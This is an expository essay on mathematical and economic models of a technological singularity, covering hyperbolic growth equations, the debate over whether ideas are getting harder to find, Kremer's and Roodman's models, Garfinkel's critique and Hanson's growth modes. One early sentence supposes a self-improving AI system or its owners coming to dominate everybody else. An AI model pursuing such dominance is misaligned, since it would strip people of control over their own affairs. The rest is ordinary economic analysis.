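# General and specific models of a technological singularity, and which survive scrutiny

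## Two kinds of singularity claim and how each can be tested

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology changes so rapidly, or becomes so capable, that human affairs cannot continue in their familiar form. People who expect one tend to define it as an event or phase that radically changes human civilisation, and perhaps human nature, before the middle of this century (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, *Singularity Hypotheses*, 2012). The term comes from a 1993 essay by the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, but the idea is older. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever faster progress and "some essential singularity" in human history. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion, in which machines that surpass people at designing machines design still better ones.

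People who forecast a singularity make two sorts of claim. A general-form model describes a feedback process without specifying who or what carries it out. For example, a larger population contains more inventors, their inventions feed a still larger population, and growth quickens for as long as the loop holds. A specific-form forecast names the path. For example, one AI project builds a system that can improve itself, the system pulls ahead of every competitor within months, and its owners (or the system) end up dominating everybody else. These labels are only descriptive. No school of thought goes by either name, and many authors make both sorts of claim in one essay. Good's intelligence explosion is a general-form model unless someone adds which laboratory will start it, in which year, and how far ahead of the others that laboratory will be.

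The nearest published distinctions come from the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. He separates local singularities, in which the capability of a single entity or small group takes off, from global ones, in which the whole economy moves. He also separates fast from slow, on a scale that runs from the speed of computers to the speed of history. Before either distinction applies, though, a reader has to know which singularity an author means, and Sandberg found nine meanings in use:

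- A. Accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it.
- B. Self-improving technology: better technology makes it quicker to develop the next technology.
- C. Intelligence explosion: smarter systems improve themselves, in a strong feedback loop.
- D. Emergence of superintelligence, by whatever route.
- E. Prediction horizon: beyond some point nobody can foresee what happens, because change is too fast or the minds involved are too far above ours.
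- F. Phase transition: a shift to a new form of organisation, such as posthuman successors to humanity.
- G. Complexity disaster: growing interconnection brings growing payoffs and growing instability, until a crisis ends the old dynamics.
- H. Inflexion point: growth follows an S-curve, and the singularity is the moment when it stops speeding up and starts to slow.
- I. Infinite progress: the rate of progress in some field reaches infinity at a finite date.

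Few people, if any, believe in infinite progress, and an inflexion point is close to the opposite of accelerating change. Sandberg's later summary, *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)* (2011), labels each model in the literature with the meanings of "singularity" it would support. Models in which an economy generates its own technology are labelled A (accelerating change), B (self-improving technology) and I (infinite progress). So an author can defend accelerating change with an equation that also contains an infinity, and a critic can attack the infinity and believe that this also refutes accelerating change, as happens in much of the dispute over singularities.

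### One equation and its exponent

Many general-form models reduce, after some simplification, to a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is the thing that grows: world output, the stock of technology, the capability of AI systems. The left-hand side is the amount by which A grows per unit of time. The constant k sets the initial pace, and the exponent p expresses how strongly the present level of A feeds its further growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes this equation as the standard starting point for AI that helps to build better AI, and Sandberg finds it in models of knowledge and technology. (Ord writes the exponent as r, Sandberg as φ.)

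Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p−1). If p is 1, the rate stays at k and growth is exponential. If p is below 1, the rate falls as A rises. If p is above 1, the rate rises with A and growth is super-exponential.

Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 0.03, with time in years. Growth then begins at 3% a year for every exponent p, and later differences depend only on p. The solution is A(t) = [1 − (p−1)kt]^(−1/(p−1)) for p ≠ 1 and A(t) = e^(kt) for p = 1.

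| p | First doubling of A | Length of each later doubling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27.6 years | 1.41 times the one before | A = 6.25 after 100 years |
| 1 | 23.1 years | the same | A ≈ 20 after 100 years |
| 1.5 | 19.5 years | 0.71 times the one before | A diverges after about 67 years |
| 2 | 16.7 years | half the one before | A diverges after about 33 years |

With p = 2, the successive doubling times are 16.7 years, 8.3, 4.2, 2.1 and so on, each half the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore take only 33.3 years in total, and A becomes infinite at the end of that period. This is the model's finite-time singularity. If A starts at 1, it occurs 1/((p−1)k) years from the start. Growth that follows this power law with p above 1 is called hyperbolic growth.

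A growth rate can keep rising without producing a singularity. In Ord's counterexample, dA/dt = A log(A), the percentage growth rate climbs without limit and A eventually overtakes every exponential, yet A is finite on every date. Sandberg reports much the same boundary in equations that the roboticist Hans Moravec tried, where a logarithmic boost to growth gives a double exponential and squaring the logarithm is enough to produce a true singularity. A power law cannot represent growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, so anyone who fits one to accelerating data will get a singularity date, whether or not the process has one.

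### What the infinity means

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects the quantity to become infinite. In the example with p = 2, A reaches 100 after 33 years and is growing at 300% a year; four months later, it is undefined. The equation does not represent energy, materials or the time needed to build a factory. Something it omits must limit growth before that date, so the date is an outer limit on the model's use, not a forecast of an event.

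Some economists think the infinity refutes the model. Sandberg discusses a 2007 paper in which Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen set two conditions on any plausible account of knowledge. Knowledge must not become infinite in finite time, and it must not have been zero at any finite date in the past. An exponent p above 1 breaks the first condition and an exponent below 1 breaks the second. Only p = 1, which gives exponential growth, meets both.

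Sandberg answers that they assume a highly abstract model of a complicated process holds for all time, which hardly any model does. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain mathematical singularities, and physicists take them as marks of where the theory stops applying. Ord makes the same point with exponential growth. A population with plenty of room grows exponentially. With a small term added for overcrowding, the equation becomes dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, and the curve follows the exponential closely at first but then levels off at K.

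This seems right, but if a hyperbolic model is bound to fail somewhere before its singularity, its defender can dismiss any failure as the expected one. Ord's criterion of success partly solves this problem by requiring the hyperbola to fit better than equally simple alternatives, such as an exponential, over some substantial stretch of the trajectory. The hyperbola should also explain why growth is so fast. The stretch may be short in time and still cover a lot of growth. With p = 2, A grows from 1 to 10 in the first thirty years and from 10 to 100 in the next three. A defender still has to say beforehand where the stretch should be.

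### Ideas that get harder to find

Nobody observes p directly. Economists build it up from an account of where new technology comes from, and the account that recent work on AI mostly borrows is semi-endogenous growth theory, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In this theory new ideas come from research effort and become harder to find as they accumulate:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is now the stock of ideas, or the level of technology. L is the number of researchers, and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ is at most 1. When it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because they duplicate work and have to coordinate (the "stepping on toes" effect). The exponent β, which is above 0, represents "fishing out", in which the easiest ideas are found first and each further advance takes more effort.

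An earlier model by Paul Romer had, in this notation, λ = 1 and β = 0. In that model, a fixed number of researchers produces steady exponential growth, and a growing number produces accelerating growth. If β is positive, a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain even exponential growth, because p = 1 − β is then less than 1. Keeping the growth rate steady requires L^λ to rise as fast as A^β. For example, if λ = 1 and β = 3, each doubling of technology requires eight times as many researchers.

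The result changes if the research workforce L grows in proportion to A, as it might if the researchers were themselves a product of the technology. The exponent on A then becomes 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β. Under those conditions, even semi-endogenous growth theory, the conservative option among growth models, yields a singularity.

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compared research effort with the growth it produced across industries, products and firms. It found that effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply. Its standard example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Keeping that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the end of the data as in the early 1970s.

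A rough calculation suggests that explosive growth is possible despite the 18-fold rise in research effort. That rise is a little over four doublings. At one doubling every two years, chip density doubled about twenty times in the same period. Dividing four by twenty gives a β of about 0.2, if λ is 1. Ideas about chips did get harder to find, which means β was above 0, but this is compatible with a singularity of this type, which needs β below λ. Extra effort still improved chips so much that a workforce growing in step with chip density would have been far above the threshold for explosive growth.

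Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, agree that research effort has risen without a matching rise in growth, but dispute that this is because ideas have become harder to find. They linked US Census records on private employers to patents from 1977 onwards. In their data, spending on research and development tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, but patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose. When a firm raised its research spending by 10%, its patents rose by about 2.6% at the start of the period and by 4.8% near the end. The older finding that patents per unit of research had declined holds among publicly traded firms but disappears when the sample includes the rest of the economy. Instead, the part of firms' growth that patents do not account for weakened.

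Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents capture only some ideas, and their estimates do not establish cause. If A means productivity, their result also does not help the case for a singularity, because more research still did not produce faster growth. But the result matters for forecasts. Bloom and colleagues infer β from the gap between effort and growth, and Fort and colleagues point out that such a β can match any data, since it may differ by sector and by decade. If β reflects the nature of discovery, AI researchers will face the same constraint as human ones did. If the gap comes from regulation, market structure or a weaker spread of ideas between firms, a β estimated from the past forty years is a poor guide to research inside an AI company.

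The essay *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* adds that people also get better at finding ideas, so growth depends on the balance between the two tendencies. It interprets the long-run pattern as acceleration and the slower growth of the past fifty years or so as an aberration. This is a claim about history, so it can be tested against historical data.

### What the past can settle

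The test needs a lot of history. In the worked example, A after ten years is 1.32, 1.35, 1.38 or 1.43 for p = 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2, and economic statistics are not accurate enough to separate those curves with any confidence. After thirty years the values are 2.1, 2.5, 3.3 and 10, which are easier to tell apart. Series that go back centuries or millennia are therefore appealing, because a general dynamic should have left a trace in them if it was at work.

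Sandberg warns that long historical series contain more data from recent times than from distant ones, and that recent events look more dramatic. Researchers who choose the turning points can, knowingly or not, choose ones that fit the curve, and those who already believe in a singularity are more likely to try equations that contain one. Population figures are less affected by these problems, but they do not measure technology directly.

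Such series provide almost no evidence about an intelligence explosion, as Sandberg explicitly says. Fitting a curve to history assumes that the singularity grows out of a large-scale process already under way, but an intelligence explosion begins only when machines can do the research that improves machines. A 1985 formal model by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, starts when machines come near human ability. Before then, computers add very little to the effective number of researchers. The model is consistent with either centuries of steady 2% growth or centuries of acceleration before that point.

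The evidence has to come from the parts of the loop instead. In *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the intelligence explosion, proposed that each side write down a curve for the returns on investment in cognition and state which versions of that curve past observations have already ruled out. These observations include human evolution, Moore's law and the progress of chess programs. The proposal is sensible because it turns a dispute about the shape of the future into one about measurable returns. When Sandberg surveyed the field, he noted a lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur, but Ord can cite a series of mathematical treatments since 2017.

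Each step added to a specific forecast makes the whole forecast less probable, unless that step is certain to follow from the earlier ones. If each of five steps is 80% likely once the previous ones have happened, the complete sequence has a 33% chance. With ten such steps, the chance is 11%. A general claim avoids this problem because it comes true if any one of many paths leads to a singularity. But a specific forecast is easier to test, because each step can visibly fail. A forecast that names a capability and a year can be proved wrong when that year ends, whereas decades without acceleration need not refute the claim that "growth will accelerate", since it sets no deadline.

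Refuting one kind of claim often doesn't refute the other. A project can fail to pull ahead even as AI research as a whole accelerates, and a takeover doesn't require acceleration. Sandberg formalises a sketch by Yudkowsky in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises linearly from a very low start. Little seems to happen for a long time, then machine intelligence passes through the narrow range between the least and most intelligent humans and keeps rising. Because this forecast assumes only linear growth, proving that p is below 1 would not refute it.

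### Four tests

A hyperbola will usually seem to fit accelerating data well, but a sequence of exponentials or the early part of an S-curve may too. Past data therefore support the hyperbolic model only where it fits better than alternatives with about the same number of adjustable parameters.

A claim can also be tested against the threshold for hyperbolic growth. The exponent p must be above 1, or, in the semi-endogenous version with a workforce that grows in proportion to technology, λ must be above β. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) rests on a claim of this type, that the feedback from automated AI research could outweigh diminishing returns. The estimate has to fall on the required side of the threshold, and its whole margin of error should too. The distance from the threshold also matters because it affects how soon the singularity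 arrives. With the 3% starting rate of the worked example, an exponent of 1.1 produces a singularity only after 333 years.

Data that arrive after a forecast test it better than data its author had already seen, provided that the forecast can be wrong. The astronomer Gerald Hawkins fitted an equation to the dates of five "mindsteps", fundamental shifts in human thinking, which get closer together as they approach 2053. His formula puts the next mindstep in late 2021 and another in about 2046. A supporter could count ChatGPT, released a year after the first of those dates, while a sceptic could say that no mindstep occurred. The definition of a mindstep does not settle which of them is right.

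The remaining test is to add what the simple equation leaves out, such as weak links and delays. A weak link is a task that more of some other task cannot replace. If nobody can speed up the work that takes a tenth of a research project's time, doing the rest infinitely fast makes the project only ten times faster. Delays can remove the singularity without preventing explosive growth. In the case with p = 2, if no doubling can take less than a year, this limit takes effect after five doublings, when A is 32. The singularity at year 33 no longer occurs, but A keeps doubling every year and exceeds 10^21 by year 100.

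## Hyperbolic growth of population and world output

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population estimates. Their formula gave an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, takes the choice of a Friday the 13th as a sign that they were joking. A month before that date, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) noted in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that the population was still finite.

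Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, sets out the serious reasoning behind the curve. Exponential growth requires no contact between people. If two separate populations each grow at 1% a year, so does their total. But people also compete for resources, which slows growth, and copy each other's inventions, which speeds it up. If copying has the larger effect, a bigger population grows at a higher percentage rate. The curve that von Foerster and his colleagues chose makes population proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the date and T is the date of the singularity. It solves the equation dA/dt = kA^p with p = 2, where A is population and k is a constant, so doubling the population doubles its percentage growth rate.

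The forecast is now 66 years old, so it can be checked against later population estimates. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) lists estimates from one million BC to 1990, and DeLong (1998) gives about 6 billion for that year. The table compares these figures with a hyperbola that passes through the 1960 estimate and goes to infinity in November 2026.

| Year | Hyperbola (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
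|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.02 | 3.02 |
| 1970 | 3.55 | 3.69 |
| 1980 | 4.31 | 4.45 |
| 1990 | 5.48 | 5.33 |
| 1998 | 7.0 | about 6 |

The population stayed slightly above the curve for twenty years, but its growth rate had already begun to fall. According to Roodman, the rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. On the hyperbola, it would have risen from 1.5% in 1960 to 2.1% in 1980 and 2.7% in 1990. The curve overtook the real population during the 1980s and then rose far above it. A month before the singularity, the hyperbola gives about 2.4 trillion people, nearly three hundred times the number alive.

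The population stopped following the curve because people had fewer children. Women had 4.97 births on average in the early 1950s and 2.47 in 2015–20. Neither von Foerster's equation nor the simplest version of the economic theory that later explained why the curve fit so well includes a term for this decline.

### Kremer's model

The economist Michael Kremer combined two older ideas. Thomas Malthus had argued that population grows until it absorbs whatever surplus technology provides. Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon had argued that more people means more potential inventors. Any number of people can use an invention at once, so its value to each of them does not shrink as the population grows.

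Let N be population and A the level of technology, and hold the amount of land fixed. Output is

Y = A N^α

with α between 0 and 1. Income per person is then A N^(α−1), which falls as more people share the same land. Population rises when income is above a subsistence level ȳ and falls when income is below it. Kremer assumes in his simple version that this adjustment is immediate, so income always equals ȳ, and

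N = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α)).

Population therefore grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. If α is two thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

The model also gives each person the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to the number of people, or gN, where g is research productivity per person. Putting the two parts together gives

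(dN/dt)/N = gN/(1−α).

This is von Foerster's hyperbola again, with p = 2. Growth accelerates only because each invention supports a larger population with more potential inventors, while people in the model become neither cleverer nor richer.

The prediction applies to areas that share technology, and these are usually much larger than a country. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but was rich because its institutions and skills let it use technology from elsewhere.

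The result mostly holds even if ideas get harder to find. Suppose technology follows the semi-endogenous equation with λ = 1, so that dA/dt = gN A^(1−β). The growth rate of population is then proportional to N^(1−(1−α)β). With α at two thirds, raising β from 0 to 1 lowers the exponent on N from 1 to two thirds, and growth still accelerates towards a singularity. Acceleration stops only when β reaches 3, because population in this example rises with the cube of technology, and the extra inventors make up for much of the added difficulty of finding ideas.

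The prediction roughly fits the figures in Kremer's table from 1500 to the 1960s. Annual population growth per billion people was 0.59 percentage points after 1500, 0.64 after 1800 and 0.67 in the 1960s. It dipped at times in between (to 0.33 after 1850), but showed no clear trend while the population rose sevenfold. By the 1980s it had fallen to 0.41.

He tested the relation more formally with regressions that estimated the exponent B in a growth rate proportional to N^B. B is p − 1, so B = 0 means exponential growth and B = 1 means the growth rate is exactly proportional to N. Roodman reports two of the estimates, 1.03 and 1.22. The second has a standard error of 0.11 and comes from data that stop in 1960. Both estimates are far from 0.

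Kremer also looked for evidence in separate regions. When the last Ice Age ended, about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut several populations off from each other. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* quotes him calling this a "natural experiment". Larger regions could hold more people, so by the theory they should have advanced further by the time Columbus restored contact. As predicted, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, which had agriculture, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunters and gatherers. Tasmania, by Kremer's account as quoted in *More people, more ideas*, lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower, fire-making and bone needles. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, which has 680 square kilometres of land, died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

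If technology were unrelated to size, the chance of five regions falling in exactly this order would be 1 in 120. But large regions also have more species to domesticate and more varied climates, and five cases are too few to separate the effects of those advantages from the effect of having more inventors. The comparison supports the claim that larger populations innovate more, but it cannot show whether growth rises in proportion to population or to some lower power of it, and a singularity date depends heavily on that.

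### From people to output

Until about 1800 most people lived near subsistence, so the history of output was largely a history of population. Afterwards a growing share of new output went into higher incomes. World output is then the better measure of humanity's capacity to innovate, and DeLong was the first to estimate it over a million years. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, uses his figures to list how long each doubling of the world economy has taken since the year 1:

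| Doubling ended in | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |
| unfinished when he wrote | more than 20 |

AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found that, in the same data, the growth rate rises roughly linearly with the size of the economy, much as Kremer found for population.

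The early rows of the table are weaker evidence than they look, because they mostly repeat the population estimates in another form. DeLong had no direct estimates of income before 1820, so he inferred income from population growth, using the relation between the two that held from the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War. Roodman objects that this relation comes from a period when societies were escaping Malthusian conditions, and that DeLong applies it to periods when those conditions prevailed. Later estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison have income per person falling slightly between the years 1 and 1000, from $467 to $453, while DeLong's method has it rising from $404 to $494.

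### Growth with random shocks

Roodman, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built his own series. It uses Maddison's figures back to the year 1 and a subsistence income of $400 a year for 10,000 BCE, when perhaps 4 million people produced $1.6 billion between them. By 2019 world output was $73.6 trillion, in the same 1990 dollars. The core of his model is the relation

growth rate = s·y^B

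where y is output and s is a constant. Roodman adds a term for depreciation and a random shock at every instant.

Roodman's model is new in how it treats shocks. Kremer's regression attaches an independent error to each observation, as if a plague in one century had no effect on the next. But when growth depends on the level already reached, a shock alters everything that follows. An epidemic that delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years also delays whatever depends on the wheel. Roodman borrowed the mathematics from finance, where economists use similar equations for asset prices. The model gives a distribution of possible histories, and it can be fitted to observations that are 5,000 years apart at the start of the series and nine years apart at the end.

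His preferred estimate of B, from data since 10,000 BCE, is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. This corresponds to p = 1.55 in dA/dt = kA^p.

Each time output doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, so each doubling takes 0.68 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 100 years, the next four take 68, 47, 32 and 22, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 315 years. With Kremer's B of 1, they would fit into 200 years.

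Applied to the real series, the model gives a median singularity date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The probability that output never explodes is about one in 10^69. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make an explosion possible without making it inevitable, but in the model it remained almost certain. Other choices of data moved the median only a little. A series that starts a million years ago gives 2060, or 2041 if it uses one observation per decade after 1950 instead of one per year. Scaling the ancient figures down gives 2050, and scaling them up gives 2043.

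These dates are less robust than they look. Leaving the shocks aside, a singularity 28 years after 2019 requires world output to double in about nine years from 2019, whereas the previous doubling took nineteen. So the median path assumes that the economy returns at once to the long-run curve, from which it had already drifted, rather than continuing its recent growth. The median date also moves later as data are added. When Roodman stopped his series in 2000, it was 2031, and with the next nineteen years of data it became 2047. With DeLong's figures, also ending in 2000, the median was 2022, which has passed.

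Roodman's own check of the model found the same drift. He fitted it repeatedly, each time only to the data before a given year, and recorded where the next observation fell in the predicted distribution. If the model were right, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, with no relation between neighbouring values. World output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th, even though by then the data used to fit the model included the start of the industrial revolution. The four values since 1990 were all low. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past. A hyperbola with random shocks captures the general rise in growth rates but misses the two most important turns of the last three centuries.

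The model does better on theory. In the standard growth models of the 1950s, output converges to steady growth because economists assumed that technology, and usually population, grew at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. Roodman lets every input depend on output. If one unit each of technology and of the other inputs produces one unit of output, doubling them all through investment quadruples output, since twice the inputs are now twice as productive. Reinvesting at the same rates then raises each input from 2 to 6 and output from 4 to 36. In his illustrative version with four inputs, zero growth is unstable unless existing technology makes further research far harder. The parameter for this effect would have to be below −9 for zero growth to be stable, and Roodman's reworking of the estimates by Bloom and colleagues gives about −3.

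That makes acceleration easy to explain, but it doesn't show that the acceleration is hyperbolic. Ronald Lee's 1988 model, from which Kremer started, has the same feedback between people and technology in a slightly different mathematical form. Its solutions are double exponentials, which never reach a singularity.

### Garfinkel's criticism

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) is the fullest case against the historical argument. Garfinkel tested the claim that the economy's growth rate rose in proportion to its size from the beginning of agriculture until the twentieth century, and found very little support for it.

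His most damaging point is that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Whether Kremer's table shows growth accelerating after the year 1 depends on the estimate for that year. In the table, population grew from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in the year 1, or 0.037% a year, and then at 0.061% a year until 1500. If the population in the year 1 was instead 255 million, or 50% more, the rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, and growth slowed. One of the datasets Roodman used gives an uncertainty of plus or minus 75% for that year. Roodman's robustness tests shift all the early figures in the same direction, so they do not address an error at a single date.

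Without the ancient figures, the case for hyperbolic growth rests on the acceleration that began around 1500 and became clear in the nineteenth century. Garfinkel thinks a one-off transition explains that acceleration at least as well. Societies that had relied on farming, muscle power and wood gained fossil fuels, mass education and organised research, and their growth rates moved to a higher range. When he ran a regression using only population data up to 1700, his confidence interval for B was about −0.2 to 0.5. That excludes the proportional growth Kremer described, though Garfinkel puts little weight on the result because the data are so poor. He also suspects that Kremer's model exaggerates the role of innovation before modern times, when much growth may have come from clearing land and spreading known crops.

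Garfinkel adds that the model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if a key parameter is estimated from recent data. Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.1 for the whole American economy. If land's share of output is one third, the exponent on population in the algebra above is 1 − 3.1/3, which is slightly below zero, and the acceleration disappears. If the model includes capital and land's share is one tenth, the exponent is 0.69 and the acceleration returns. Whether the model predicts a singularity therefore depends on a disputed estimate of β and a rough guess about the importance of land in ancient economies.

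Roodman replied that rejecting B = 1 misses the main question, because any B above 0 makes growth super-exponential and produces a singularity, only later. He is right, and his own estimate of 0.55 would also reject Kremer's value. But the earlier data still don't rule out ordinary exponential growth, because their interval for B, −0.2 to 0.5, includes zero.

Roodman also objected to the method. Anyone can lay any curve over a population series and call the discrepancies errors. Comparing curves requires stating beforehand how the errors should behave, for example that each is independent of the one before. Under that assumption, an S-curve that levels off in 1950 visibly fails, because every later error has the same sign. Neither Garfinkel nor most others who have argued about these series state a model of the errors. Roodman did, and his own hyperbola fails by that standard too, because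 its errors run high in the nineteenth century and low since. He accepted in the same exchange that growth may be best seen as episodic.

Christiano defended continuous acceleration as simpler than the main alternative, which describes history as three periods of exponential growth, for foraging, farming and industry. In his reply to Garfinkel, he pointed out that the alternative has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit the data better even if it is false, and each specific version of it has a lower prior probability. It also fits the data since 1500 badly, and those are the only data both sides trust. He conceded that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too poor to use, but thought that dropping them mostly returns people to their prior views.

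Garfinkel's answer to the point about 1500 seems strong. A transition that spread unevenly across the world over several centuries would look like a smooth acceleration. Maize and potatoes from the Americas also gave Old World populations a one-time boost at the start of that period. Simplicity would be a fair reason to prefer a single equation if both descriptions fit equally well, but on Roodman's test the single equation fits poorly where the measurements are best.

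### The slowdown since 1960

Scott Alexander's essay "1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled" (2019) plots the doubling times of the world economy against the date. For most of history they fall along a nearly straight line that would reach zero early in the twenty-first century, but around 1960 they stop following it.

In Christiano's list, the doubling of world output that ended in 1960 took 20 years. With B at 0.55, the next three doublings should have taken about 14, 9 and 6 years, and the singularity should have come in about 2003. In fact they took 15, 20 and more than 20 years. A commenter on Christiano's essay observed that the economy had never before doubled three times without a lasting rise in its growth rate, and suggested that the fastest growth in history may already be over. Christiano still expected acceleration to resume eventually, though he had little idea whether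 it would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075.

Kremer had already explained why population growth would slow. In his fuller model, population takes time to respond to better technology, so income gradually rises above subsistence, and rises further as innovation speeds up. If people with high incomes choose to have fewer children, population growth eventually falls. The economist Oded Galor explains this choice by arguing that advancing technology raised the value of education, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. Francis Heylighen, whose account Sandberg summarises, describes the same change in biological terms, as a move from fast reproduction to heavy investment in a few offspring. He believes the wider acceleration can continue through technology alone.

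*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses the fall in fertility to explain both the long acceleration of growth and the steady growth of income in the richest countries over the past 150 years. Before fertility fell, ideas raised output, output raised population, and a larger population produced more ideas. This feedback ended once families stopped having more children as their incomes rose. In semi-endogenous growth theory, if the number of researchers grows at a rate n that no longer depends on output, the growth rate of technology settles at λn/β. With λ = 1, β = 3 and n = 1%, that is a third of a percent a year.

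Roodman is not fully convinced, because American income per person has grown at a steady 1.7% a year since 1820, even though population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. If population drives ideas, income growth should have slowed too. One possible answer is that the share of people who do research rose fast enough to compensate, and Bloom and colleagues did find a large increase in research effort. But a share cannot rise forever, and it would be a coincidence if it had offset slowing population growth so closely for two centuries.

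The fertility decline explains why growth should stop accelerating, but it explains much less well why growth slowed when it did. When the doubling time of world output lengthens from 15 years to 20, annual growth falls from 4.7% to 3.5%, or by 1.2 percentage points. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, population growth fell only from 2.0% to 1.8%, so it directly accounts for about 0.2 points of that fall. Most of the rest came from slower growth in output per person.

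### What the record supports

World output took a thousand years to double in the first millennium and nineteen years at the start of this century. No plausible correction to the ancient population figures would eliminate that difference. A theory in which the growth rate is naturally constant has to explain the acceleration. Feedback between people and ideas is a simple explanation, and it also fits the ranking of Kremer's isolated regions.

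The shape of the acceleration is much less certain. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, who relies on the accelerating pattern in his own forecasts, calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to a hyperbola. He adds that rejecting the hyperbola would not make a future explosion implausible, because the main alternative, Robin Hanson's sequence of separate growth modes, also allows for another speed-up. This is a fair point about what is possible, but Hanson's model gives forecasters only two or three past transitions to generalise from, whereas the hyperbola seemed to offer twelve thousand years of data.

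The singularity dates deserve little weight. Von Foerster's will fail next month, and the median date from DeLong's series has already passed without a singularity. Roodman treats 2047 as a sign that the long-run system is unstable and does not expect infinite output that year. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up to his model, the same feedback made output grow explosively until it exhausted them, then collapse to almost nothing.

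Growth accelerated while extra output led to extra people who could have ideas, and it stopped accelerating after that link broke. If the theory is right, hyperbolic growth won't resume on its own, because nothing in present birth rates would cause it to. Even in the United Nations' high projection, population growth slows from 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100. Hyperbolic growth would need some other way of turning output into research effort, and Roodman, Davidson and Karnofsky all have AI in mind.

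## Growth as a sequence of separate speeds

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) sets out the main alternative to the hyperbola, a series of exponential growth modes. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, fitted this model to 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. Most of the estimates are DeLong's, but for dates before 10,000 BC Hanson substituted two newer population estimates of about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million in 750,000 BC.

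A growth mode is a process that doubles at a fixed interval. Hanson revised the paper several times, and his preferred model in the version of May 2000 has these modes:

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode | Growth due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown | about 16 doublings |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150-fold | 8.9 doublings |
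| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250-fold | 7.6 doublings |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140-fold | more than 9.2 doublings |

The top row tracks the size of the largest animal brains. Hanson included it as a reference point but admitted that brain growth is not obviously comparable with growth in output.

In the bottom row, the doubling time of 6.3 years and the date of 2020 for the industrial revolution look wrong, because the world economy has never doubled that fast and the industrial revolution began centuries earlier. Both figures result from the way Hanson joins one growth mode to the next.

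### Sharp and smooth transitions

Hanson first added the modes together. In such a sum, a fast-growing term starts out too small to notice, then overtakes the others. Four terms fitted visibly better than three, but the fourth was hard to interpret. It doubled every 58 years, dominated from 1730 to 1903, and seemed only to smooth the transition from farming to industry.

He therefore tried a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form, which economists use to describe how easily one input can replace another:

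C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y the new one and C their combined output. If a is 1, C is the sum of x and y. As a rises, C approaches whichever of x and y is larger, so the economy switches abruptly when the new mode overtakes the old. As a falls towards 0, the transition becomes extremely slow.

Differentiating the formula shows that the growth rate of C is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, where the new mode's weight is y^a/(x^a + y^a). That weight follows an S-curve and takes 4.4/(a × the difference between the two growth rates) years to rise from 10% to 90%.

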